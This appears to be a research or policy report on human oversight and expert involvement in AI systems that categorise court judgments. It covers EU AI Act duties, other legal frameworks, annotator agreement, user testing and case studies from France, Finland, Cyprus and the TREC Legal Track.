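Under *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people whom the deployer assigns to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults;
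- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

These abilities need only be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances, which leaves providers some discretion. Even so, the power not to use the system in a particular situation and the power to override it closely match two of the expert group's 2019 examples of human command.

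Article 14 is narrower than human command in two ways that matter for a case-law database. It gives powers to whoever the court assigns to oversight, which could be a registrar rather than the judges who search the database. It also covers only the period of use, after someone has chosen the categories and labelled the reference set.

In the earlier example of an imaginary court, the search page shows judges only 20 decisions. If that system were high-risk, a judge with oversight powers could override it by disregarding the list. But that would not reveal the other decisions, and Article 14 contains no express duty to make them available. The court with the five-year contract can never suspend the service, which would be hard to reconcile with the power to stop it, but Article 14 would still give that court no say over the supplier's taxonomy.

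### What the court must do

Under Article 26, a court that deploys a system must take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The requirement of authority brings this duty close to human command, because a junior clerk who could comment on the software but not overrule it would not qualify. The court may decide how to organise its staff and resources to do this. It must monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

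Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty applies to public bodies and to private organisations providing public services. *Recital 96*, which explains the duty and is reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the administration of justice among those services. A commercial company running a research service for courts might therefore also need to make an assessment if it were a deployer.

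According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.27*, a compliance guide, the assessment describes how the organisation will use the system, whom it affects, the specific risks, the oversight measures and the response if a risk materialises. The deployer reports the results to the national supervisory authority. For a tool that ranks precedents, the court would have to consider the litigants whose cases might depend on a judgment that the software ranked too low. The assessment is the closest the Act comes to the broad review of a system's effects that human command involves, but it covers fundamental rights and not, for example, how a ranking gradually changes the way lawyers argue.

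| Element of human command | Duty under the AI Act for a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| Decide not to use the system in a particular situation | Yes, for the people responsible for oversight |
| Override its output | Yes, but with no express rule that a correction must survive the next update |
| Stop the system | Yes |
| Reach every decision without the software's labels or ranking | No express duty |
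| Review wider effects | Partly, through the fundamental rights assessment |
| Involve end users at every step | No |

The Act differs most from Palmirani's method in that it does not require providers to involve end users. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work, but this does not give them a role in building it. Article 95 encourages stakeholders to take part in design, but only through voluntary codes of conduct. A provider could therefore comply with the Act without asking any judges or clerks what the categories should be.

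### When the duties begin

The main duties for systems in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. In CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), adopted that June, CEPEJ reported a postponement to December 2027 and wrote that justice systems "could potentially" be high-risk. The EU completed the change on 8 July with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates in the Official Journal of the European Union are:

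- **2 December 2027:** the duties begin for high-risk systems in Annex III, including those in point 8(a).
- **2 August 2030:** providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if the design has not changed. If the design changes significantly after 2 December 2027, the duties apply from then.

The EU said it postponed the deadline because technical standards and national authorities were late. Standards matter because a provider that follows them can presume that it complies with the corresponding duties. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). The new dates are fixed, so further delay to the standards will not move the deadline automatically (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

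Courts and publishers that provide or deploy AI systems must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not those systems are high-risk. The original text required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The July amendment weakened this requirement, and the text in the Official Journal of the European Union now specifies that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. For a court with an exempt sorting tool, the duty may be the only rule in the Act that directly concerns the clerks who use it.

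### The Council of Europe's two conventions

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, has no list of high-risk uses. Its definition of AI, quoted by CEPEJ, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that may influence their surroundings. A public database that uses machine learning to label judgments could easily meet that definition and still be exempt from the AI Act's main duties.

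States that ratify the convention must protect judicial independence and access to justice when public authorities use AI. They must also provide for transparency and oversight suited to the context and the risk. They must manage risks throughout a system's life and, in doing so, consider the views of relevant stakeholders "where appropriate". This supports involving judges and clerks from the design stage, but each state decides how to apply the convention. A clerk could not use the convention alone to demand to join the project team.

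Convention 108+, the modernised data protection treaty that Palmirani cites, protects the people whose data a system processes. Article 9 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it is based solely on automated processing and their views have not been considered. They can also ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them. A litigant might rely on these rights if software rejected an appeal because of its category. The rights are of little use to a lawyer who wants to know why a database ranked a judgment 200th, because the ranking is not a decision about the lawyer.

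### Two national rules

Under Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of September 2025, only judges and prosecutors may decide how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what ruling or order to make. This applies whatever the risk class of the software involved. Software may still label a judgment "taxation", but a judge or prosecutor must decide whether tax law governs a case.

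The same article gives the Ministry of Justice power to regulate AI that organises court services or simplifies judicial work. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the ministry also authorises trials and use of AI in the ordinary courts. Italian judges are therefore in command of the decision in each case, but the ministry decides whether a court may use a categorisation system. The law also covers lawyers, whom point 8(a) leaves out. Under Article 13, professionals may use AI only for support, their own intellectual work must predominate, and they must tell clients which systems they use.

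Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The resolution has its own lists of high-risk and low-risk uses. Classifying and grouping cases is low-risk if a person supervises it. Detecting relevant binding precedents is also low-risk if the software does not replace human assessment. Reaching conclusions about how the law or a precedent applies to particular facts is high-risk. A tool that finds precedents for judges from the facts of a case could therefore be low-risk in Brazil and high-risk in the EU.

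Resolution 615 comes closer than the AI Act to Palmirani's "every step". It lists human participation and supervision at all stages of development and use among the foundations for AI in the courts. But it makes an exception for auxiliary tools that automate procedural services or support decisions, and much categorisation software fits that description. It also refers to human participation in general, so a team of engineers and one legal adviser might satisfy it without consulting the clerks who will use the system.

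## How do legal experts take part in building the system?

An engineer who drops every category with fewer than 50 judgments makes a decision about the law, perhaps without noticing. Building a categorisation system involves many such decisions, and a lone legal adviser who attends occasional meetings will miss most of them. Palmirani lists the steps in her method but rarely separates the lawyers' decisions from the engineers'. The table shows one workable division, combining her recommendations with the practice of the projects described below.

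| Step | Legal experts decide | Engineers decide | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal criteria | What the sorting is for, and which legal distinctions matter | Whether the texts contain enough information to apply the criteria | Legal and ethical checklist, with reasons and rejected options |
| Taxonomy | Names, definitions and hierarchy, and which rare categories must stay | File format and storage of old versions | Dated versions, with a reason for each change |
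| Annotation manual | Tests and examples for each label | How annotators mark the text on screen | Dated versions, and a log of annotators' questions |
| Reference set | Each label, and how to settle disputes | Sampling, labelling software and agreement statistics | Every annotator's original label, the final label and who chose it |
| Technique | Which errors do most harm, and how much explanation users need | The model and its settings | Technical checklist, with test results for each category |
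| Screens | What users must see beside a label | Layout, speed and access rights | Designs shown to users, their objections and the replies |

Palmirani wants the documentation to cover the classification criteria, the technology, how often annotation takes place, the annotators' level of legal expertise, the validation method and the accuracy measure, among other things. Her list does not include the experts' objections. Without a record of these objections, a later reader can see that lawyers were involved but not whether they changed anything.

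### Criteria, taxonomy and manual

The criteria for categorising cases depend on the system's purpose. A court that wants to send new claims to the right division needs categories that match its divisions, while a lawyer looking for precedents needs categories that match legal issues. Legal experts have to decide whether a criterion such as a claim's value matters, although engineers can tell them if the files rarely state it.

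The taxonomy then defines how the categories relate. In Palmirani's civil law example, "damages" divides into "lost profits" and "consequential damages", and lost profits are linked to income such as a salary or pension. An engineer can store those links but needs a lawyer to say whether they hold in a particular legal system. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, go further and have annotators label cases against a model of the elements that determine the outcome. Software is then trained on those labels to predict and explain outcomes, so an element missing from the model will also be missing from the explanations.

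An annotation manual tells annotators when to apply each label. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024), in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, show how hard it is to write one. They had eight law students label 200 provisions of EU regulations, with two or three students on each type of label. The manual defined a "reference" as a mention of a document that can be considered law. One student counted international technical standards as law and another did not. They still differed after more than ten rounds of training, although one extra sentence in the manual would settle the question.

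The students also disagreed about provisions such as "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework", which can be read as imposing an obligation or conferring a power. Settling this in a manual requires taking a position in legal theory, so a lawyer should make the choice and record the reason.

When a language model does the labelling, the expert-written manual becomes the main means of controlling quality, according to *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), because it has to supply the expertise that human annotators used to bring. Earlier research on political science concepts, summarised in the paper, found that giving a model the full manual instead of only a label's name materially changed how valid its labels were. The one-line definitions in the Supreme Court prompt described earlier would leave most borderline questions to the model.

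### Labelling the reference set

The people who label are often students with legal training, not judges or senior lawyers. For *HKJudge* (2026), a collection of Hong Kong judgments, the researchers chose ten graduate students of legal linguistics from 30 candidates and trained them until each scored above 80% on texts with known answers. The students discussed difficult cases in meetings and a group chat, and took borderline ones to senior experts. Much of the difficulty was in telling a party's "admission" from an "assertion".

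*ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025) describes a different arrangement for Italian judgments. Each of the three annotators highlighted the principles of law in 20 judgments, and the other two reviewed the result. The researchers considered legal training essential because judges often paraphrase a principle without quotation marks or a citation. Review takes less work than having everyone label every judgment, but a reviewer who can see a colleague's label may accept it without question. Measuring how often lawyers would agree on their own therefore requires independent labels.

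Independent labelling takes a lot of time. Each of van Dijck and colleagues' students trained for four to eight hours a week over three months, then spent another 30 to 50 hours on the 200 provisions. A language model can save time by proposing labels for people to accept or change. *Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an earlier project that did this for US opinions on traffic stops in drug cases. The annotators worked faster, with no harm to the results, and did not come to rely on the model completely.

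### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Two lawyers can often agree by chance, especially when a label is rare, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two lawyers each read the same 100 decisions and decide whether to apply the label "data protection". Lawyer A applies it 30 times, lawyer B applies it 35 times, and they agree on 85 decisions.

| | B applies the label | B does not | Total |
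|---|---|---|---|
| A applies the label | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| A does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

Observed agreement is (25 + 60) / 100 = 0.85. To find the agreement expected by chance, imagine that both lawyers keep their totals but hand out labels at random. They would both apply the label in 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105 of cases and both withhold it in 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.455, which makes 0.56 in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the lawyers actually achieved:

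kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.29 / 0.44 ≈ 0.66

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two lawyers, A and B, review the same 100 decisions. A applies the label to eight and B to seven, but never to the same decision. They still agree on the 85 decisions that neither labelled. Chance agreement is 0.86, so kappa is about −0.08. Reporting only "85% agreement" would hide that the lawyers never agreed on an example of the category.

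Under a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 indicates "substantial" agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that also works with more than two annotators, has a stricter convention. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of Czech court decisions, cites 0.80 as sufficient and 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha for the 100 decisions in the first example is also about 0.66. Agreement on the same labels is therefore "substantial" under one convention but just below the minimum under the other, so a court should set its threshold before it sees the result.

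An average can also hide large differences between categories. Before revising their labels, Van Dijck and colleagues' students scored 0.91 on references to other laws, 0.49 on prohibitions and 0.25 on powers. The students were also not always consistent with their own earlier labels. When they relabelled 20 of the provisions, one student's kappa between the two rounds was −0.08 for "if–then" statements. The sample is small, but the other students had agreed fairly well with this one, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the result. Van Dijck and colleagues think the student found more than one answer justified.

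### Should a majority vote erase a legal opinion?

Most projects end with a single "gold standard" label for each text. *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023), a review of legal data sets for machine learning, found that every data set had removed all traces of disagreement. The publications often gave little information about how the first labels became the final ones. According to van Dijck and colleagues, the review covered 29 publications, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Lawyers had therefore disagreed fairly often, but users of the finished data could not see where.

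When annotators disagree, settling on one label can remove mistakes, such as those caused by skipping a paragraph, and it gives a court the single answer it needs to send each claim to one division. But a majority vote can discard a defensible minority reading as if it were a mistake. With three annotators, a 2–1 split also produces the same label as a 3–0 agreement.

Asking a senior expert to decide doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Van Dijck and colleagues had one of themselves act as arbiter, to correct mistakes but leave genuine disagreements alone. Agreement on prohibitions had risen to 0.71 when the students revised their own labels, and it rose to 0.98 after the arbiter's changes. They concluded that the arbiter had probably applied a personal interpretation of the manual. Software trained on such labels learns one person's reading, and the high agreement score makes that reading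 look like a consensus.

Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026), in *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, kept and studied the disagreements between two legally trained annotators. The annotators read 1,015 passages from French judgments, each paired with an article of the Civil Code, and decided whether the court had applied the article without naming it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs (kappa 0.33). A third annotator settled the other 339 and answered "no" in 92.6% of them. Many disputes were about whether the passage contained legal reasoning or only described facts.

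Two-thirds of the false positives from the best software fell on disputed pairs. A high share is expected, because a false positive can only occur where the final answer is "no", and about 56% of those pairs were disputed. But the software still did worse on disputed pairs than chance would explain, and the same pattern appeared in all ten language models that Floro and colleagues tested. Users could therefore use a record of the disputes to decide which labels to check first.

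The French passages were also unusually hard because the researchers had kept only pairs that o3, an OpenAI model, classified as implicit citations. In a control sample of 100 pairs that o3 had rejected, the first two annotators disagreed on only two. A court can expect most of its labels to be uncontroversial, so its experts can concentrate on the rest.

A majority should be able to correct a mistake but not erase a reasoned legal position. Projects have tried several ways to keep the two apart:

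- **Private revision.** Van Dijck and colleagues told their students where they disagreed but not what the others had chosen. Agreement rose for most categories, and no student had to give way to a more confident colleague.
- **Negotiation.** Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, had annotators of Italian case law record how certain they were and then discuss their labels.
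- **Reasons.** For *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), pairs of experts marked the passages that explained the outcome of human rights cases. They often chose different passages, so the researchers classified the sources of disagreement.
- **A limited arbiter.** The arbiter in *Mining Legal Arguments* could choose only among labels that the annotators had proposed, and the researchers published everyone's original labels along with the final ones.

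If both readings are sound, the simplest solution is to keep both labels, as with the backpay opinion. Where the categories exclude each other, the database can show the chosen label with a note that experts disagreed. Courts already publish this kind of disagreement in dissents, so a database that deletes its annotators' disagreements gives readers less information than a court does. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2024) used divided votes at the European Court of Human Rights as evidence that a case was difficult.

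Language models can help to find the difficult texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts agreed 93% of the time on texts that several models labelled the same way, but only 60% of the time on texts they labelled differently. The texts were not necessarily legal ones. Models can also agree on a wrong label because they share a bias. Six of Floro and colleagues' ten models answered "yes" to at least 84% of the French pairs, although the correct answer was "yes" for only 44%. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

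### Volunteers or appointed experts

Some legal websites let lawyers, academics and students add their own labels to judgments. According to Palmirani, these volunteers can spot mistakes and quickly update the categories when the law changes, as it did with stalking.

She objects that volunteers use everyday words instead of legal terms and apply categories inconsistently. One profession can also dominate the tagging. If mostly tax lawyers visit a revenue authority's website, the tags will reflect what tax lawyers look for. In her ratings of techniques, user tagging scores 5 out of 5 for keeping up with change, but 1 each for accuracy and standardisation.

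*Observational Equivalence* reports that crowd workers agreed with one another much less than experts did on easy texts, but the researchers' own coders, who were attentive non-experts, agreed about as much as the experts. Care and instruction may therefore explain much of the gap. Crowd workers are also a poor stand-in for lawyers who correct a database they use every day and who may know a specialist area better than the appointed annotators.

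Appointed experts are few and expensive, and if they all come from one court or university, they may share a view that other lawyers reject. But a court can train them, measure how often they agree and ask them to justify a label, which is rarely possible with anonymous volunteers. The best arrangement is probably for volunteers to propose labels and appointed experts to decide. Palmirani likewise wants legal experts to evaluate users' tags. A volunteer's tag should stay out of the reference set until experts have evaluated it.

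### Classification rules that lawyers can write

Lawyers usually have little say over the technique because they cannot read a trained model, though they can read a search query. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (Westermann, Šavelka and colleagues, 2021) presents CASE, a tool that helps people turn queries into classification rules. The user selects a category, and CASE lists its most typical words. The user then joins words with AND, OR and NOT, and immediately sees which texts the rule catches, including the wrong ones. The user can add or exclude words until the rule stops improving.

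One such rule, "cannot OR apparent OR prohibit OR definition", finds the section of a US judgment that contains the court's analysis. It reached an F1 of 0.85, compared with 0.93 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The phrases that mattered most to the random forest included "is not", "that" and "be", which don't help a lawyer understand its results. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it will miss an analysis containing none of its four words, and can add another word.

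Westermann and colleagues compared the CASE rules with four kinds of machine-learned classifier on four sets of legal texts. They trained on only 20% of each set, to imitate projects with few labelled examples.

| Task | F1 of rules written with CASE | F1 of the best machine-learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Role of sentences in veterans' claims | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Sections of court decisions | 0.82 | 0.95 |
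| Security measures in trade secret cases | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Value of sentences for interpreting a statute | 0.54 | 0.64 |

The handwritten rules performed worse on every task, though by just 0.06 on trade secrets, where there were only 33 cases to learn from. Writing the rules also revealed an error in the experts' labels for one trade secret case. The rules generally had fairly high precision but low recall, which does more harm than low precision in a search for precedents.

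The researchers wrote the rules themselves, so the experiment does not show that a court clerk could do as well. The experiment also predates current language models. Still, a readable rule could be useful for a rare category that a trained system cannot learn, such as the prisoners' rights cases discussed earlier. A clerk could write the rule, which would then be the record of what the clerk decided.

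### Designing the screens

Legal experts can help shape the interface by explaining how they do their work. *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research* (2025) examined how legal practitioners in China search for precedents. Its proposed tool helps with each step of the search separately instead of turning a question directly into an answer, so the user stays in control throughout.

Lawyers can also spot misleading displays. Palmirani warns against charts that show absolute numbers where proportions matter. A bar chart with 300 successful asylum appeals in one city and 30 in another makes the first court look more generous, but that court may hear ten times as many appeals. An asylum lawyer would see at once what a client might conclude from the chart, even if an engineer regarded the choice of scale as a matter of style.

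### The TREC Legal Track, 2006–2011

The fullest account of lawyers shaping such a system concerns a related task, labelling documents for discovery in US civil litigation. In discovery, each side must hand over the documents that the other validly requests. Lawyers traditionally read each document and labelled it as responsive to the request or not. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) reconstructed how lawyers and computer scientists automated this work together. They studied 102 documents and interviewed seven people, including most of the project's coordinators.

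Jason Baron, a lawyer, initiated the Legal Track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of research exercises run by the US standards institute NIST. He was director of litigation at the US National Archives, which had to search White House emails for the government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Keyword searches found about 200,000 emails, which took 25 archivists and lawyers six months to review. They had no time even to sample the other 19.8 million. Baron approached computer scientists and the Sedona Conference, a legal think tank, and they set up the track together.

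Lawyers wrote fictional complaints and requests for documents, and teams of researchers and companies tried to find all the documents each request covered. The first collection they searched held seven million documents from real lawsuits against tobacco companies. One request was for all documents about placing tobacco products in films and television shows.

From 2008, experienced litigators served as "Topic Authorities". They explained to the teams what a request covered and ruled on whether particular documents were relevant. Law students and professional reviewers first labelled the samples used for scoring, and the Topic Authorities had the final say.

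The participants had to negotiate what "relevant" meant. Teams accustomed to web search found the requests vague, and a litigator's idea of relevance could change as a case developed. The Topic Authorities criticised some teams for defining relevance ad hoc and for asking poor questions. They advised teams to explore the collection early, bring example documents to meetings and revise their approach repeatedly.

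Because many requests ask for "all" documents, the coordinators of the TREC Legal Track put recall ahead of precision when they decided how to measure success, though precision still mattered for cost. Other TREC exercises checked only documents that at least one team had found. The Legal Track's coordinators also sampled documents that every team had rejected, which gave a more reliable estimate of how many relevant documents the teams had all missed. A court could check its case-law database in the same way by having lawyers read a sample of judgments that did not get a label.

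Lawyers, teams and coordinators all concluded that more time with the Topic Authorities was better, and some teams blamed their low recall on too little contact. The work also changed the lawyers' view of their own profession. In 2009 the Topic Authorities reported "flagrant errors" in the human reviewers' labels. A later article, whose first author had been both a Topic Authority and a coordinator, used results from 2008 and 2009 to argue that software-assisted review could be more accurate than manual review, and courts still cite it. Litigants first used software-assisted review in a civil case in 2012.

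This history is good evidence that close participation is possible, but weaker evidence that it caused the success. There was no parallel project without lawyers to compare it with, and the interviewees had helped run the exercise. One of the three researchers had also worked for a company that took part. Delgado and colleagues point to unusual advantages: years of funding and effort, lawyers and scientists of similar professional standing, and existing legal rules about what counts as a proper search. They also note that public interest groups, which could have spoken for future plaintiffs and defendants, did not take part.

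The Topic Authority's role would not transfer directly to a public database. Each team had to reproduce one litigator's idea of relevance, which makes sense when that litigator is responsible for the client's response. But a case-law database serves lawyers on opposite sides of the same question, so a single authority would impose one side's reading on everyone. A court would need a panel instead, and would have to record the panel's disagreements.

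Later research has mostly been smaller or about other tasks. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (2024) argued that researchers still needed to design with lawyers before they could make specific recommendations for AI systems. *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (2026) involved lawyers in design through written memos and one-to-one interviews, but it was about the legal risk of medical AI. *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025), based on interviews with legal experts, cites the Legal Track as a sign that such collaboration works only with lasting support. None of these studies follows lawyers through several years of defining, labelling and testing categories.

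### When IT design is an extra job

Lasting support is hard to provide in a busy court. *Designing technology for legal work* (Esko, 2025) examines AIPA, a Finnish case and document management system that the Ministry of Justice began in 2007. User involvement became a leading principle of the project in 2012. Judges and court secretaries joined working groups, tested the software and trained colleagues, and some judges became "product owners" who helped direct development. Esko interviewed 13 people, including eight end users from six district courts.

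Most of the legal experts saw the design work as an addition to their real job. One secretary who trained colleagues had to use personal time to study the system. One judge managed the project locally while still working full-time on cases. Another judge had time set aside for the project, with a deputy for half of the court sessions, and described the court as properly resourced.

Another obstacle, besides time, was that the IT architects discussed the system in meetings while the legal experts discussed procedure. The chief information officer on the advisory board observed that people without experience of IT design understand a system only when they see it in practice. A judge who tried the criminal-case version found it too slow to use in hearings and thought the developers should have given more weight to how judges work in the courtroom. Early trials in real hearings might have revealed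 these problems sooner than meetings did.

AIPA manages cases and does not classify judgments, and 13 interviews cannot represent every Finnish court. But a categorisation project would need the same kind of help from the same people, probably for longer, since the taxonomy has to change with the law. A court that wants its clerks to write definitions and settle disputed labels should reduce their other work by the number of hours this takes.

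Esko also found that the system allowed only judges to check the distribution of documents, so secretaries could no longer do it for them. This design choice about access rights moved work from one profession to another, but it was no longer possible to find out who had made it.

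## How do users test the system and keep it under review?

The Finnish judge found AIPA too slow for hearings, a problem that no design meeting had revealed. Palmirani lists validation by end users separately from technical measures such as F1. She asks for intensive testing "with different classes of end-users", but each court has to work out the details itself.

### Who takes part, and what they do

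How useful a label is depends on the user. "Employment" is enough for a clerk filing a claim but too broad to be much help to a lawyer looking for precedents on backpay. The table outlines a possible test for a system that sorts both incoming filings and published judgments.

| Users | Whom to recruit | Task | What to measure besides accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Specialists and generalists, from trial and appeal courts | Find the precedents on a question for which experts have already listed the relevant judgments | Share of the list found, time taken, and whether the judge found a contrary decision |
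| Clerks | Staff who file documents every day, including new recruits | File one batch with the software and a similar batch without it | Errors left after checking, and time taken including corrections |
| Lawyers | People who usually act for opposite sides, such as employers and employees | Prepare opposite sides of the same dispute | Whether each side finds its strongest authority |
| Non-specialists | Litigants without a lawyer, journalists, students | Find a judgment on an everyday problem and explain its label | Wrong conclusions about what the label or an empty results page means |

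Most testers should be people who did not help build the system, because anyone who wrote the definitions already knows what a category covers. Non-specialists are especially useful for detecting what Palmirani calls an "illusion of completeness". For example, a tenant who sees 12 judgments under "eviction" may assume there are only 12.

Users can compare work with and without the software by having half the clerks file a first batch with it and half without it, then swap for a second batch. People usually work faster the second time, and the swap keeps that gain from counting for or against the software.

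The time measured should include the time spent correcting mistakes. Suppose filing a document by hand takes five minutes and checking the software's suggestion takes three, so the software saves 200 minutes per 100 documents. If it also leads to two more misfiled documents per 100, the saving disappears if each one takes 100 minutes or more to trace and move. Timing only the clerks who file the documents would leave out this extra work, which often falls on another office.

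CEPEJ's *1st AIAB Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written by its Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, recommends that judges, lawyers and administrators help evaluate tools. The board also wants evaluators to measure practical benefits, such as smaller backlogs and faster processing of new cases.

### Why a score of 95.1% can hide a failure

Suppose a court tests its software on 1,000 judgments. In 950 of them the judges applied settled law, and in 50 they decided a novel question.

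| Type of judgment | Number | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 950 | 931 | 19 | 98% |
| Novel | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 951 | 49 | 95.1% |

The novel judgments make up 5% of the collection but account for 61% of the errors. Lawyers also need reliable labels most for these judgments, because textbooks do not cover them yet and few later judgments cite them. Macro-F1 might not reveal the problem, because the novel judgments may be spread across all the categories.

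The overall score can rise while the system gets worse at the harder task of labelling novel judgments. If a new version labels 945 settled judgments correctly but only 10 novel ones, its overall score is 95.5%. A supplier could truthfully advertise an improvement, although accuracy on novel judgments has halved.

Legal experts should decide which judgments are novel before they see the software's results. Otherwise they may call a judgment novel because the software got it wrong, or settled because the label looks right.

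The test also needs enough novel judgments, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten. If the software labelled four of those ten correctly, its true accuracy on novel judgments could plausibly be between 17% and 69%. With 20 correct out of 50, the range narrows to between 28% and 54%. Testers should collect extra novel judgments and report accuracy on them separately, so that the extra cases don't distort the overall figure.

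A court with these results could still use the software for settled law and have clerks label the rest, provided the software can distinguish settled judgments from novel ones. Suppose it flags 100 judgments as uncertain, including 35 of the 50 novel ones, and the clerks label all 100 correctly. The software would label the other 15 novel judgments and, at 40% accuracy, get nine wrong, compared with 30 if it labelled all 50. However, the clerks would also have to read 65 settled judgments, most of which the software would have labelled correctly.

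### A test protocol from Cyprus

The Council of Europe project behind Palmirani's report also produced a more detailed test protocol, though for software that summarises judgments. Ragazzi (2024), in *AI Tools for the Automatic Summarisation of Judicial Decisions in Greek*, drafted it for the Supreme Court of Cyprus, which had about 20,000 decisions with summaries by legal experts. The protocol has three stages:

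1. The software summarises a set of decisions, and legal experts compare the results with the existing summaries. They count factual mistakes and check particular features, including the thematic keywords, the grounds of appeal and the precedents cited. The developers adjust the instructions to the software and repeat the exercise until the scores settle at a sufficient level.
2. The developers build an automatic scoring tool, run it on the same decisions and adjust it until its scores match the experts'.
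3. The developers run both tools on the dataset, and experts check a random sample of the summaries and the scores.

This method would suit categorisation well, since thematic keywords are a kind of category. The checklist also covers confusing the lower court's decision with the Supreme Court's, a mistake that an accuracy score can hide. Software that makes this mistake might correctly label an appeal as "negligence" but record the wrong side as the winner.

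The protocol has two weaknesses that a court should correct before copying it. The developers tune the software and the scoring tool on the same decisions, so good scores may not carry over to other decisions. A court should set some decisions aside for the final test. Ragazzi also tells developers to change the scoring tool if its score is lower than the experts', but gives no instruction for a score that is too high, which is the greater danger because bad work would then pass.

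Slides in data.europa.eu's *Webinar open judicial data* describe how the same project scores summaries. Testers rate each part (topic labels, facts, law, conclusion and remedies) for correctness and completeness. The label "Federal Taxation", for example, is correct for the backpay opinion but incomplete for a lawyer who needs to find it under civil rights.

### Who can stop a release

In Ragazzi, the developers agree the required quality with the legal expert, which gives the expert some influence over the release. Palmirani does not specify who decides whether to release the software. If only the project manager decides, the software could be released even after users report serious problems.

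A stronger arrangement is a panel with at least one member from each class of users. Before testing begins, the panel sets a minimum score for each type of judgment, and the system can't be released unless it meets every minimum. The project manager can ask the panel to lower a minimum, but the panel must record its reasons. In the example above, a minimum of 80% for novel judgments would have stopped the release despite the overall score of 95.1%.

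Publishing evaluation results would make it harder to waive a minimum quietly. CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls for open publication of evaluations before courts deploy a tool, and warns that people may lose confidence in systems if they cannot scrutinise the evaluations. For tools that help judges draft decisions, the board also recommends a gradual start in one or more pilot courts. This approach would work for categorisation too, since a pilot court can return to its old method more easily than a whole country can.

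### Routing appeals at the French Cour de cassation

France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, has used software since 2020 to help send appeals to the right civil chamber. The software, built by a single data scientist, sorts the *mémoires ampliatifs*, the briefs that set out the grounds of appeal. The Greek Ministry of Justice's account of AI in the French courts, *Αυτοματοποίηση και Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στη Γαλλική Δικαιοσύνη* (2026), explains that staff previously had to know nearly 200 subject codes to sort the briefs.

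The court built the tool from 200,000 old briefs, according to *Réponses à Madame Marie-Pierre de la Gontrie et Monsieur Christophe-André Frassa* (2024), the answers that the Union syndicale des magistrats, the main judges' union, gave to a Senate inquiry. The court had presumably already assigned those briefs to chambers, so the labels probably came from those assignments.

If so, the court avoided relabelling thousands of briefs, but the software was also trained on any mistakes staff had made. Retraining on newer briefs would be even riskier because the software has influenced where briefs go since 2020. Labels taken from recent routing would partly repeat its own output, except where someone has corrected it.

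According to the union, the software has a 95% success rate and has relieved the court's junior judges of part of the routing work. The union suggested it as a model for a tool to schedule criminal hearings, which is a good sign because the union represents judges and is generally wary of AI. But it does not explain who measured the 95% or on which briefs, and it gives no error rate for the staff who did the work before. A 5% error rate would be an improvement if staff had sent 8% of briefs to the wrong chamber, but five times worse if they had misrouted only 1%.

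The Cour de cassation (2025) reports that the tool has considerably improved the organisation of the service. The court built the tool itself, so a count of briefs that chambers send back or transfer would be firmer evidence. The court describes the tool as an aid, and the union's word "partly" suggests that people still route some appeals. A routing mistake is easier to notice than a wrong label in a database because the chamber has to read the brief anyway.

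The clearest evidence of user involvement concerns the court's future tools. In May 2024 the court set up a working group that included judges from all six chambers, two senior registry staff, a data scientist and a data engineer. The group asked all the court's judges and registry staff what they needed from AI. It also heard from about 20 outside experts and representatives, including lawyers, but none of its members was a lawyer in private practice.

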